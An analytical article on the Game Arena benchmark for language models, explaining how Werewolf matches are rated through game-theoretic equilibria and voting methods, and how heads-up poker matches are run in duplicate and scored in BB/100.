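The Game Arena version closely resembles Werewolf Arena, which Google Research released with its code in July 2024. The technical report doesn't cite the earlier project and credits the new game to Hann Wang, Chuck Sugnet and Tom Mason of Google Cloud. Both benchmarks have the same number of each role and the same winning conditions, but they differ in several other ways.

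| | Werewolf Arena (2024) | Game Arena (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks next | Highest bidder | Players in turn |
| Length of discussion | Eight messages | Up to two per player |
| Votes needed for exile | More than half | More than any other player |
| Memory | Observations plus the player's own summaries | Full log plus earlier reasoning |
| Teams | One model per side | Models mixed across sides |
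| Games | 10 per pair of models | More than 31,000 in total |

The main new feature in 2024 was bidding for turns to speak. Before each message, every player bid a number from 0 to 4, where 0 meant wanting only to listen and 4 meant having to answer someone. The highest bidder spoke, and ties favored players the last speaker had mentioned. Bailis and colleagues wanted to test when a model chooses to speak as well as what it says. Most players bid 0 at the start of a debate, while about 40% of bids from players who had just been mentioned were 4s.

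But bidding also rewards or punishes talkativeness. In ten games between GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4's two werewolves took an average of 3.13 of the eight speaking turns, and Gemini's two took 1.75. Bailis and colleagues think the extra talking helped Gemini's villagers spot the werewolves. They also note that GPT-4's villagers spoke more than Gemini's, 6.25 turns to 4.86, but this follows from the werewolf figures, because each side's villagers got the turns that the opposing werewolves didn't take.

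Speaking in turn gives every player an equal chance to talk, so the benchmark no longer measures how well a model chooses when to speak. But Kaggle's released code still contains a bidding routine, and the announced order may not hold in every game.

Mixing the teams is probably the more important improvement. When one model played all the villagers and another played both werewolves, a player could look for the two who wrote differently from the rest, which has little to do with catching lies. Bailis and colleagues thought both models were good at noticing this difference. In game 74048843, the same method would have linked Jamie, a werewolf, with Charlie, the Doctor.

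The longer discussions may add less. After every message, Bailis and colleagues asked the 2024 players how they would vote, without counting the answers, and found that a majority usually formed between the second and fifth messages. If current models settle on a vote as quickly, much of Game Arena's second round comes too late to affect the vote.

The older games also hint that Alex might have done better by claiming to be the Seer. When a Seer named a werewolf, the village exiled that werewolf 91% of the time if GPT-4o was the Seer and 55% of the time if Gemini 1.5 Pro was. Even the lower rate is better than Alex managed by correctly accusing a werewolf without claiming the role. However, each rate seems to rest on only about 11 cases, and the models are now old.

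## Werewolf: how the models were rated and ranked

Players in Werewolf win or lose as a team, so when the village wins, a Seer who found both werewolves gets the same result as a villager who voted for the wrong player every day. A player's chance of winning also depends on its role. In the self-play games under the final rules, Gemini 3 Pro won 57% of the time on the village team and 43% as a werewolf.

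Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues reject raw win rates because they mix a model's skill with its luck in which roles it is dealt. In a benchmark this large, though, that luck mostly averages out. The 31,472 games had 251,776 seats, or about 31,000 for each of the eight models. If the two sides' chances of winning differed by 13 percentage points, as they did in self-play, luck in the deal would typically change a model's overall win rate by about 0.03 percentage points.

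A plain average also weights each role by its number of seats, a problem that more games don't fix. Villagers fill four of the eight seats and the Seer fills one, so a model could play the Seer terribly and its average would barely drop. The team instead used a calculation called game-theoretic evaluation, which gives more weight to the roles and opponents that best distinguish the models.

### From prompts to roles

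Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) designed the method in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* for leaderboards like Chatbot Arena, where the public supplies the questions. An Elo rating there reflects average performance on whatever people ask, so if many users send nearly the same prompt, that prompt counts many times.

To show the effect, they started with 17 models and 500 prompts, then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. With 250 copies added, Gemini dropped well down the Elo ranking, but under their own method it stayed first even with 500. They also simulated developers who always released the model that would get the highest Elo rating, and those developers kept improving the skill that the prompts over-represented. A developer who optimized for raw win rates in Werewolf would have a similar reason to concentrate on playing ordinary villagers.

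*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) had already treated evaluation data as a game, but its method, *Nash averaging*, worked only for two players with opposite interests. Liu and colleagues needed three players, one to choose a prompt and two to choose competing models. Game Arena's version replaces the prompts with Werewolf roles.

It also needs no judge. Liu and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge the answers in their experiment, and acknowledged that it may have favored its own. Three of the method's inventors, Siqi Liu, Ian Gemp and Marc Lanctot, also worked on Game Arena.

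### The contest behind the ratings

The calculation starts with a win rate for each model in each role:

v(model, role) = games the model won in that role / games it played in that role

The calculation uses only 32 win rates, one for each of the eight models in each of the four roles. It doesn't account for who a model's teammates were, so the method relies on the lineups being well mixed.

Three imaginary players then compete over this table of win rates. Player A and Player B each choose a model, and a role player chooses a role. Their payoffs are:

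- Player A: v(A's model, role) − v(B's model, role)
- Player B: v(B's model, role) − v(A's model, role)
- Role player: the size of that difference, ignoring its sign

Players A and B both want the model with the higher win rate. The role player wants a role in which the two chosen models differ as much as possible, and earns nothing from a role that both play equally well.

### Choosing an equilibrium

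The ratings come from an equilibrium of this contest, a way of playing in which no player can do better by changing only its own choices.

In a Nash equilibrium, each player chooses independently, possibly at random with fixed probabilities. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination (a role, a model for A and a model for B) from known probabilities and privately tells each player its own part. No player can gain on average by ignoring that advice. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium in which the mediator draws the three parts independently.

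Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues avoided Nash equilibria because they might put all the weight on the single role that separates the models most, and luck in that role could then decide the ranking. Liu and colleagues also caution that Nash equilibria can be very hard to compute with three players, and that a game can have several. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, and the rules of the game don't determine which one to use.

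A game usually has many correlated equilibria as well, but any blend of two of them is also a correlated equilibrium. This makes it possible to single out the one with maximum entropy, which spreads its probabilities most evenly. That equilibrium gives some probability to as many models and roles as the equilibrium conditions allow.

This choice may weaken the protection against duplicates. Liu and colleagues tested ordinary maximum entropy with Nash equilibria and with coarse correlated equilibria, in which players must decide whether to follow the mediator before hearing its advice. The ratings changed when they added copies of prompts. To fix this, they modified the entropy to count identical options as one. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe only ordinary maximum entropy, so entering several near-copies of one model might shift every model's rating. This is probably a minor problem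 with eight fairly different models, but it could grow as companies enter more versions of the same model.

### A worked example

The win rates below are invented, and the example has only two models and two roles.

| Invented win rates | Seer | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60% | 40% |
| Model Y | 50% | 46% |

A game has two werewolves for every Seer. If each role is weighted by its number of seats, X wins (60 + 40 + 40) / 3 = 46.7% of the time and Y wins (50 + 46 + 46) / 3 = 47.3%, so Y has a slightly higher raw win rate.

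Suppose Player A chooses X and Player B chooses Y. If the role is Seer, A earns 10 points, B loses 10, and the role player earns 10. If the role is Werewolf, A loses 6 points, B earns 6, and the role player earns 6.

The contest has a Nash equilibrium in which A and B both always choose X and the role is always Seer. A or B would lose 10 points by switching to Y, and the role player can't gain by switching because there is no difference between A's and B's choices in any role. In another Nash equilibrium, A and B both choose Y and the role is always Werewolf. X is therefore the better model in the first equilibrium and Y in the second, even though the data are the same.

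The maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium gives a single answer. The mediator draws from these combinations:

| Role | Player A | Player B | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seer | X | X | 18.5% |
| Seer | X | Y | 11.7% |
| Seer | Y | X | 11.7% |
| Seer | Y | Y | 7.5% |
| Werewolf | X | X | 18.5% |
| Werewolf | Y | Y | 32.0% |

Werewolf never appears with two different models. If it did, the role player would ignore the advice and choose Seer, which is worth 10 points instead of 6.

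A model's rating is what Player A would gain by ignoring the mediator and always choosing that model. Following the mediator earns A nothing on average, because A and B are in identical positions.

- **Always X:** A gains 10 points when the role is Seer and B has Y (19.2% of draws), and loses 6 when the role is Werewolf and B has Y (32.0%). That is 1.9 − 1.9 = 0.
- **Always Y:** A loses 10 points when the role is Seer and B has X (30.2%), and gains 6 when the role is Werewolf and B has X (18.5%). That is −3.0 + 1.1 = −1.9.

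X is therefore rated 0 and Y is rated −1.9%, even though Y has the higher raw win rate. This happens because the method lets a large advantage in a rare role outweigh a smaller one in a common role. That is a reasonable way to find differences between models, but Y is still the better choice for winning as many games as possible when roles are dealt randomly.

The example also shows why nearly all the real ratings are negative. In an exact equilibrium, no switch can bring a gain, so no model can rate above zero. Google DeepMind's *polarix*, the software library for these calculations, gives zero as the maximum for the same reason. A negative rating doesn't mean a model lost more games than it won.

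### Allowing for noise

Before solving the contest, the team adjusts the win rates for uncertainty. It treats each win rate as the center of a bell curve and calculates the probability that a random draw from one model's curve is higher than a draw from the other's. Wider curves move this probability closer to 50%, so the role player should have less reason to pick roles where the differences between models may be luck.

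Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use the standard deviation of a single game, √(v(1 − v)), as the width of the curve. For the invented Seer win rates of 60% and 50%, the standard deviations are 0.49 and 0.50, and X has about a 56% probability of coming out ahead. For the Werewolf rates of 46% and 40%, Y has about a 53% probability of coming out ahead.

This formula doesn't quite serve its purpose, because the spread of single-game results stays close to 0.5 however many games a model has played, while the uncertainty in its average falls with more games. If the code follows the printed formula, the adjustment shrinks all the gaps by about the same factor and does little to single out the unreliable ones. Each model probably played the Seer almost 4,000 times, so its win rates are fairly reliable anyway. The confidence intervals also account for luck separately, because the team recalculated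 everything for each bootstrap sample.

A rating of −5% doesn't mean five fewer wins per 100 games, because the contest uses these compressed gaps and its own weights for roles and opponents.

### The ranking

| Model | Equilibrium rating | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | +0.10% | −0.01% to +0.21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36% | −0.67% to −0.05% |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% | −1.72% to −0.52% |
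| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% | −1.98% to −0.64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% | −4.33% to −3.01% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23% | −6.05% to −4.41% |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% | −6.17% to −4.39% |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% | −7.93% to −5.63% |

Gemini 3 Pro's rating is slightly above the theoretical maximum, presumably because the software finds only an approximate equilibrium. Its interval is narrow partly because the best model in any sample will have a rating close to zero.

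Gemini 3 Pro's interval puts it in first place, but only 0.04 points above the top of Gemini 3 Flash's. Its lead is clearer in the Elo ratings the team also calculated from the Werewolf games, again with the lowest model set to 0. Gemini 3 Pro scored 151 (interval 144 to 160) and Flash scored 124 (116 to 132).

Kelly was right that Gemini models held the top two places on the leaderboard, but only first place is well supported. Flash, in second, has an Elo rating of 124 and GPT-5.2 has 122, and their intervals overlap. With a two-point gap, Flash should be on the winning side 50.3% of the time when the two models finish on opposite sides. Claude Opus 4.5 is close behind GPT-5.2, and its interval also overlaps slightly with Flash's.

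Near the bottom, the two Grok models are practically tied. GPT-5 mini's interval overlaps both of theirs, although it is clearly last by Elo, 39 points below Grok 4.

Even the best and worst models are much closer in Werewolf than in chess. Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5 mini by 151 points, so it should win about 70% of the games in which they finish on opposite sides. In the chess ratings, the top model should score over 99.9% against the bottom one. A Werewolf player shares the result with teammates it can't control, whereas a chess player makes every move for its side, so the smaller gap doesn't necessarily make Werewolf a worse test of skill.

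By 2 April 2026, GPT-5.4 had replaced Gemini 3 Pro at the top with a rating of +0.08%, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was second with −0.38%. The leader always rates close to zero, so these ratings can't measure progress from one version of the leaderboard to the next. Gemini 3 Pro's higher rating of +0.10% in January therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 is a weaker player.

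### Strengths and weaknesses by role

A model's rating is the sum of the contributions from each role. In the invented example, X's rating of 0 is the sum of +1.9 for Seer and −1.9 for Werewolf, and Y's rating of −1.9 is the sum of −3.0 for Seer and +1.1 for Werewolf. The top model doesn't have to be the best in every role. In an example from Google DeepMind, three specialists each get the highest score on one task, but a generalist that does fairly well on all three gets the highest rating.

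In the real results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning had negative contributions as the Seer. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that these models struggle to share what they know without attracting suspicion. That is plausible, but a Seer can also fail by investigating the wrong players or keeping quiet for too long, and a win rate doesn't show which of these mistakes a model made.

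GPT-5 mini had strongly negative contributions in every role, while both Gemini models reportedly had positive contributions in all four. But Flash's leaderboard score is −0.36%, and four positive contributions can't add up to a negative score. The role chart may use a different zero point from the leaderboard, such as the average model.

The Seer results help explain where game-theoretic evaluation and Elo differ. Both rank the models in the same order but space them differently. With both scales adjusted to run from 0 for GPT-5 mini to 1 for Gemini 3 Pro, Sonnet 4.5 drops from 0.64 by Elo to 0.45 by equilibrium rating, and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning drops from 0.33 to 0.23. No other model drops by more than 0.05. Sonnet and Grok are also the two models with a reported weakness as the Seer, which should lower their equilibrium ratings more than their Elo if game-theoretic evaluation gives the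 Seer more weight than its one seat in eight.

### Checking the order with voting methods

The team checked the ranking with election methods, following the framework in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) by Marc Lanctot and colleagues. Each game counts as a vote for each model on the winning side over each model on the losing side. With two werewolves and six opponents, a game produces up to 12 votes.

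In Copeland's method, one model beats another if it gets more votes when the two are compared. A model scores one point for each opponent it beats and half a point for each tie. Ranked Pairs goes through the same results from the largest margin to the smallest and accepts each one unless it would create a cycle with those already accepted, for example if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

The brackets in this table show 95% confidence intervals.

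| Model | Elo | Copeland score | Ranked Pairs place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 151 (144–160) | 7 (7–7) | 1 (1–1) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 124 (116–132) | 6 (5–6) | 2 (2–3) |
| GPT-5.2 | 122 (115–130) | 5 (4–6) | 3 (2–4) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 110 (103–119) | 4 (4–5) | 4 (3–4) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96 (89–105) | 3 (3–3) | 5 (5–5) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 50 (43–59) | 2 (1–2) | 6 (6–7) |
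| Grok 4 | 39 (33–48) | 1 (1–2) | 7 (6–7) |
| GPT-5 mini | 0 | 0 (0–0) | 8 (8–8) |

Elo, Copeland and Ranked Pairs all give the same order as game-theoretic evaluation. This agreement is weaker evidence than four independent checks would be, because those three methods use the same votes. The votes also contain no cycles. Gemini 3 Pro beats all seven other models, Flash beats all but Gemini 3 Pro, and so on down to GPT-5 mini, so Copeland and Ranked Pairs have to agree.

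Ranking methods can disagree on other data. In one set of results in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, the agent that came first under Copeland was seventh under Borda, which awards points for each place in a ranking.

The lack of cycles is the more useful finding, and it took many games to establish. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found an average of 0.047 cycles per sample in bootstrap samples of the full 31,472 games, compared with 2.048 in samples of only 1,000 games. In a smaller Werewolf benchmark, luck could easily make it look as if some models have a special advantage over others.

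According to the report, game-theoretic evaluation also separates the models better than a team version of Elo or OpenSkill, a rating system for team games. Its advantage over the pairwise Elo ratings in the table is less clear. Those ratings separate Gemini 3 Pro from Flash more convincingly than the equilibrium ratings do, but they separate Flash from GPT-5.2 less convincingly.

### Good players and good teammates

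A model could be a strong player but a poor partner, so the team also tried to measure cooperation. It first ranked all 28 pairs of different models. One pair beat another if both of its members won a game that both members of the other pair lost.

The results were inconclusive. Many pairs were only a few Elo points apart, and three tied for first place under Copeland. This is more likely because the pairs were too similar in strength than because data were missing. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues think missing data may have contributed, because 368 of the 756 entries in their comparison table were zero. But 336 of those had to be zero, because two pairs that share a model can't play each other under the team's definition. Only 32 of the other 420 entries were missing.

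The team then asked what happens to a group when one model takes another's place. Here a group means the players who share a role in a game, such as the four ordinary villagers. V(group) is the share of its games that a particular group won. The substitution index for models a and b is:

S(a, b) = the average, over all groups containing a, of V(group) − V(the same group with b in place of a)

If a group wins 60% of its games with model a and 55% with model b instead, the difference is +5 percentage points. A positive index therefore means that a is the better teammate, and a negative one means that b is.

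Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues explain the sign backwards when they write that a positive value means "there is a benefit of replacing model a with model b". Their conclusions still fit the other rankings. Bringing in Gemini 3 Pro helped in every role, whichever model it replaced. Flash and GPT-5.2 helped unless they replaced Gemini 3 Pro, while GPT-5 mini and both Grok models were generally weak teammates. The charts probably subtract in the opposite order from the printed formula, because otherwise the model that wins most would also be the worst teammate.

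The index provides less information about cooperation than its name suggests. Each game has only one Seer and one Doctor, so for those roles the "group" is a single player and the index is the difference between two win rates. For villagers, eight models can fill the four seats in 330 combinations, so each combination has an average of about 95 games. A win rate from 95 games has a standard error of about five percentage points, although averaging over many groups reduces the noise.

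A model that plays well on its own will raise its group's win rate even if it doesn't cooperate especially well. A better test of teamwork would be whether pairs of models win more often than their separate results predict.

### Measures of behavior that didn't work

The team also tried to score how the models played, using several simpler measures. None of them separated the models well.

Most models had a survival rate of around 0.5 when playing key roles, such as the Seer and the werewolves. Survival is a poor goal in a team game, because a Seer who names a werewolf and dies that night may have won the game for the village.

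Identification precision, which measures how well players pick out their opponents, was about 0.65 for every model, while the voting success score was close to 1.0. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute this to conformity, in which players settle on a target during the discussion and then vote together, partly to avoid standing out. A vote can also hide what a player knows, as when Taylor voted against a fellow werewolf in the game Yui described.

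The speed and margin of victory hardly varied either. Most games are probably too short for one model to win much faster than another.

These failures leave the reasons for Gemini's lead unclear. Kelly credits the Gemini models with noticing when players' votes don't match their public claims, and with using this to build agreement among teammates. That may be correct, but none of these measures tests it. Researchers could test it better by checking the private reasoning in the game records to see whom each villager suspected before the discussion led everyone to agree on a suspect.

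## Poker: how the matches were set up and scored

Poker is easier to score than Werewolf because each match has only two players, and one wins what the other loses. The main difficulty is luck, because a weak player with good cards can stay ahead of a strong one for thousands of hands.

### A sample hand

In heads-up no-limit Texas Hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and up to five shared cards go face up on the table. The chips both players bet during a hand form the pot. A player wins the pot by making the better five-card hand from the seven available cards, or by betting until the other player folds (gives up).

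Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues show a hand in which GPT-5 mini has two tens and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the queen and four of clubs. Both start with 200 chips. Before the deal, GPT-5 mini has to bet 1 chip (the small blind) and Sonnet has to bet 2 (the big blind), so there are always chips to win. Four rounds of betting follow.

| Round | New shared cards | Betting | Pot afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
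| Preflop | None | GPT-5 mini raises to 6, Sonnet calls (matches the bet) | 12 |
| Flop | Queen, seven, six | Sonnet checks (passes), GPT-5 mini bets 4, Sonnet calls | 20 |
| Turn | Ace | Both check | 20 |
| River | Four | Sonnet bets 10, GPT-5 mini calls | 40 |

At the showdown, the players compare cards. Sonnet's two pairs, queens and fours, beat GPT-5 mini's tens. Sonnet collects 40 chips, 20 of which were its own, so its profit is 20 chips, or 10 big blinds.

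GPT-5 mini's pair of tens was the better hand until a queen came on the flop, so losing the hand isn't evidence that it played worse than Sonnet.

"No-limit" means that either player can bet all its remaining chips at any turn, which greatly increases the number of decision points in the game. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) gives a count of about 10^161 for a version with larger stacks, compared with about 10^13 for poker with fixed bet sizes.

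### Why strong play needs randomness

On the river, GPT-5 mini had to put in 10 chips for a chance to win 30, the 20 already in the pot plus Sonnet's bet of 10. Calling breaks even if GPT-5 mini wins 10/40, or 25%, of the time.

Suppose Sonnet makes this bet only with hands that beat the tens or as a bluff with worthless hands. If fewer than 25% of its bets are bluffs, GPT-5 mini should always fold. If more than 25% are bluffs, it should always call. At exactly 25%, calling and folding are equally good, so GPT-5 mini can't gain by changing its play.

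A bluff risks 10 chips to win 20, so it makes money if GPT-5 mini folds more than a third of the time. GPT-5 mini should therefore call two times in three with hands like these.

A fixed rule such as "always call with tens" therefore fails against an opponent who figures it out. A player can get some variety from the cards, for example by bluffing with certain weak hands and giving up with others, but strong play also requires choosing different actions with the same cards in the same situation. The best move in chess stays the best even if the opponent expects it, but in poker, as Brown and Sandholm explain, an action's value depends on how often the player takes it.

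Game-theory-optimal (GTO) play extends this balance to the whole game. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, no opponent can beat a GTO strategy on average. In rock-paper-scissors, GTO play means choosing each option at random a third of the time. Brown and Sandholm (2019) point out in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that the guarantee also requires the players to alternate seats if one seat has an advantage.

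Exploitation means adjusting to a particular opponent's mistakes. Against someone who always plays rock, GTO play only breaks even, while always playing paper wins every time. Li (2026), in *CEO-Poker*, describes these as two different problems. If U(s, t) is the average profit of strategy s against strategy t, they are:

- **GTO play:** choose s so that the lowest U(s, t), over every possible t, is as high as possible.
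- **Exploitation:** choose s so that U(s, t) is as high as possible for the t that the opponent seems to be using.

Exploitation earns more if the player has read the opponent correctly. But a player who always chooses paper will lose every round once the opponent switches to scissors.

Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) divide mistakes similarly in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*. An expected-value mistake is an action that GTO play never takes in that spot, and it loses money even to an opponent who never adapts. A frequency mistake is a reasonable action taken too often or too rarely, such as always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors, and it loses no money until an opponent takes advantage of it.

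Provost and colleagues found that language models vary their play too little, so frequency mistakes matter here. The models seem to look for the best action with the cards they hold, without considering what other hands they would play the same way. This makes them predictable. A fixed GTO opponent wouldn't exploit that, but opponents in Game Arena can adapt, so they at least have a chance to exploit it.

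### Programs that had already beaten professionals

Specialized programs had mastered no-limit hold'em years before language models tried it. In 2015, Claudico became the first program to play professionals at the game in a public match. It lost to a team of four that included Doug Polk, who later commentated on Game Arena's livestreams.

Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four top specialists in January 2017. They played 120,000 hands over 20 days, and Libratus won by an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, according to *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017).

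In 2019, Pluribus did the same at a table of six. Carnegie Mellon University reported that it played 10,000 hands against a pool of 13 professionals, five at a time. According to Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker*, it won about $480 per 100 hands, which is 4.8 big blinds at the stakes used.

Both programs learned by playing against themselves, using versions of a method called counterfactual regret minimization. A program using this method starts by playing at random. After each simulated hand, it works out how much better or worse it would have done with each action it passed up. This difference is called regret, and the program chooses actions with higher regret more often in future hands. In two-player poker, the average of its strategies gets closer to GTO play over time.

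The result is a rough plan for the whole game, which the program refines during play by calculating ahead from the current situation. Computing the rough plan for Pluribus took eight days on one server and would have cost about $144 at 2019 cloud prices.

The language models in Game Arena could not consult such a program, so they had to rely on a written description of the hand and whatever they had learned about poker in training.

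### The rules of the matches

Game Arena's rules differ both from ordinary poker and from the older contests between poker programs.

Each player starts every hand with 100 big blinds, so a bad loss can't leave a model short of chips for the rest of the match. In an ordinary cash game, by contrast, the winner keeps the chips on the table and can use them in the next hand, and in a tournament, a player who loses all their chips is out.

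The older computer contests also reset the stacks, but to 200 big blinds. Smaller stacks limit how much a player can lose in one hand, which makes the results less noisy. They also restrict the very large late bets that lead to some of the hardest decisions in poker.

The matches are divided into episodes of 100 hands. During an episode, the prompt contains a complete record of its earlier hands, so a model can study its opponent. Each new episode starts with no record. The older contests avoided long histories by treating every hand as a separate game. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues kept the history within each episode because they wanted to test adaptation and language models can read long records. Short episodes keep the prompts manageably short and let the team run many episodes at once.

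A professional may study a regular opponent over many thousands of hands, while a model in Game Arena has had, on average over an episode, about 50 to learn from. That is enough to detect broad habits. For example, an opponent pays the small blind in about half the hands, so by the end of an episode it has had about 50 chances to raise from that seat. An estimate of its raising rate would have a standard error of at most about seven percentage points. Rarer situations, such as a huge bet on the river, may come up only once or twice.

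This is a demanding test of adaptation. In the Pluribus paper, Brown and Sandholm wrote that existing techniques for exploiting opponents needed too many hands to compete with people outside small games. Pluribus itself didn't adapt to its opponents. Comparing the models' profits early and late in each episode could show whether they learn anything useful from the record.

Both players see each other's private cards after every hand, even if someone folded. In ordinary poker, a player who folds usually doesn't find out whether the other was bluffing. If GPT-5 mini had folded to Sonnet's bet on the river, it would still have learned that Sonnet had a queen and a four and had called a raise with them before the flop.

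The team chose this rule to help models learn about their opponents faster, which makes sense with only 100 hands. But it also removes much of the uncertainty in reading an opponent, and it makes predictable play riskier than usual because every bluff is revealed when the hand ends. A model still has to infer its opponent's cards in the current hand from the betting.

Professional players helped write the prompt, which sets the goal of maximizing expected value, or average profit. It recommends GTO play as the starting point and departing from it only to exploit a weakness the model has noticed. In contests with human players, money gives the players a reason to pursue the same goal. In 2015, for example, the organizers divided $100,000 among the four professionals partly according to how much each one won.

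Setting one goal makes the models easier to compare, but no model can follow the GTO advice exactly. The calculation is far too large to do in a written reply, so a model can only imitate what it has learned about GTO strategy. It also has no random-number generator to help it mix its actions in the right proportions. The default API settings usually add some randomness to its replies, but it can't use that randomness to bluff exactly 25% of the time. The rankings therefore partly reflect how well each model turns this advice into decisions, and a prompt with different advice might favor different models.

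The prompt also asks the model to explain its actions using standard poker ideas. These include pot odds (the price of a call compared with the pot), fold equity (the value a bet gains because the opponent may fold), and range advantage (having the stronger set of possible hands, given the betting so far). In pilot tests without this request, models often gave no strategic reasons for their actions. The request may also affect how they play, since a model that has to discuss pot odds is more likely to calculate them.

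A model has up to 60 minutes for each action, far longer than a person would get at a table. If it makes two illegal bets in a row, the harness checks or folds for it, which keeps thousands of unattended games moving. A human dealer would have the player correct the bet. In the sample hand, GPT-5 mini would have lost 10 fewer chips if it had given two garbled replies on the river.

Finally, there is no rake, the cut that casinos and poker sites usually take from the pot. Without it, one model's losses equal the other's winnings. The guarantee behind GTO play requires this.

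### Playing the same cards twice

The team used duplicate poker to reduce the effect of luck. The software shuffles the cards for a 100-hand episode in advance, and the two models play the episode twice. The second time, they swap seats and receive each other's cards.

The sample hand shows how this helps. In the second version, Sonnet has the tens and GPT-5 mini has the queen and four. As a made-up result for that version, suppose the betting goes the same way until the river, where Sonnet folds its tens instead of calling.

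| Deal | GPT-5 mini's cards | Sonnet's cards | Sonnet's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Two tens | Queen and four | +20 chips |
| Swapped (invented) | Queen and four | Two tens | −10 chips |
| Total | | | +10 chips |

Over the two deals, Sonnet came out 10 chips ahead. The queen and four won for both models, but Sonnet lost less with the tens. If both models had played exactly alike, Sonnet's total would have been zero. The original deal alone would make Sonnet look 20 chips better.

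The Claudico match used the same method. Ganzfried explains in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015) that each professional had a partner in another room who played the same deals from the other side. A person who played the same deal twice would know which cards were coming. Language models don't have this problem because they start each episode with no memory of the others.

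Duplicate poker removes only part of the luck. If one model folds before the flop and the other plays on, the remaining cards affect only one of the two results. The models also receive different histories as an episode goes on, so they may play identical cards differently for reasons unrelated to skill.

The reduction in variance may be modest, although Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe it as significant. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016), duplicate matches combined with another technique made the confidence intervals only about 20% narrower. That helps as much as playing about 1.6 times as many hands, but it still leaves a lot of luck in the results.

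A method called AIVAT does much better by estimating how much of each result came from lucky cards and random choices, then subtracting that amount. When the program DeepStack played professionals over 44,852 hands, its raw result was 49.2 big blinds per 100 hands, plus or minus 22. The AIVAT result was 48.6, plus or minus 4, according to *DeepStack* (2017). To get AIVAT's full benefit, researchers must know the probabilities behind at least one player's choices, which nobody knows for a language model. But they could still use Game Arena's public records to correct for the luck of the cards.

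### Big blinds per 100 hands

The leaderboard ranks models by big blinds won per 100 hands, or BB/100:

BB/100 = 100 × (chips won ÷ chips in a big blind) ÷ hands played

A model that wins 3,600 chips in 9,000 hands, with a big blind of 2 chips, has won 1,800 big blinds, so its score is 20 big blinds per 100 hands (BB/100).

For comparison, strong professionals win around 5 BB/100, according to Provost and colleagues. A player who folds at the first opportunity in every hand loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, which averages 75 BB/100 if the opponent never folds first. A model that loses more than that would do better by folding every hand.

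A model's score depends on its opponents, so a high score doesn't mean that the model plays better than a professional. GPT-5.2, which finished first, won about 47 BB/100 against other language models. That is over three times Libratus's margin in 2017, but Libratus was playing some of the best specialists in the world.

Each model's score is its average result against nine opponents, with the same number of hands against each. Winning an extra 90 BB/100 from one weak opponent adds 10 BB/100 to the overall score. Brown and Sandholm favor two-player poker partly because a bad player at a larger table can make a mediocre player look good. A round-robin has some of the same problem, since a model can raise its score a lot by winning heavily against the weakest entrant.

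The most profitable model may not be the hardest to beat. Li built a poker system that failed to beat Slumbot, a program that plays close to GTO. But one version of Li's system won much more than Slumbot did against opponents with obvious flaws. In a tournament full of flawed players, such a system could finish above a sounder one. BB/100 measures profit against this group of models, so adding or removing a model could change the ranking.

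### Why the benchmark needs so many hands

In each matchup, the two models played 10,000 deals twice. The full round-robin of 900,000 hands gave each model 180,000.

GPT-5.2's 95% confidence interval, 40 to 54 BB/100, shows why the team needed so many hands. The interval extends about 7 BB/100 either side of its midpoint. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way, so the standard error is 7 / 1.96, or about 3.6 BB/100.

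The 180,000 hands make 1,800 blocks of 100. The standard error of an average equals the spread of individual results divided by the square root of their number, so with a standard error of 3.6, block results have a spread of 3.6 × √1,800, or roughly 150 big blinds. A model with a true average of 47 could therefore easily lose 100 big blinds in one block and win 200 in the next.

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) reports that Dong Kim, a human professional who had also faced Libratus, lost to a newer program by 35.8 BB/100 over 7,500 hands, with a standard error of 18.8. That implies a similar spread, about 160 big blinds per 100 hands. After correction for luck, his loss was 16.5 BB/100.

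With a spread of 150, the margin of error shrinks slowly:

| Hands played | Blocks of 100 | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 3,800 | 38 | ±48 BB/100 |
| 20,000 | 200 | ±21 BB/100 |
| 180,000 | 1,800 | ±7 BB/100 |

The first row matches PokerBattle, a 2025 online contest in which nine language models played about 3,800 hands each. A sample of that size could separate a very strong model from a very weak one, but it couldn't reliably rank models 20 or 30 BB/100 apart. Even over 80,000 hands in the Claudico match, the professionals' winning margin of 9.16 BB/100 was statistically significant at the 90% level but not at the 95% level, according to Ganzfried.

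Halving the margin of error takes four times as many hands. A benchmark with this spread would need about 350,000 hands to detect a professional's typical edge of 5 BB/100. Game Arena can use fewer because the gaps between many of its models are much larger.

The published intervals may be slightly too wide. The bootstrap resamples whole episodes, and if it draws the two versions of a mirrored episode separately, it doesn't account for the luck that cancels out between them. Resampling them as a pair would fix this.

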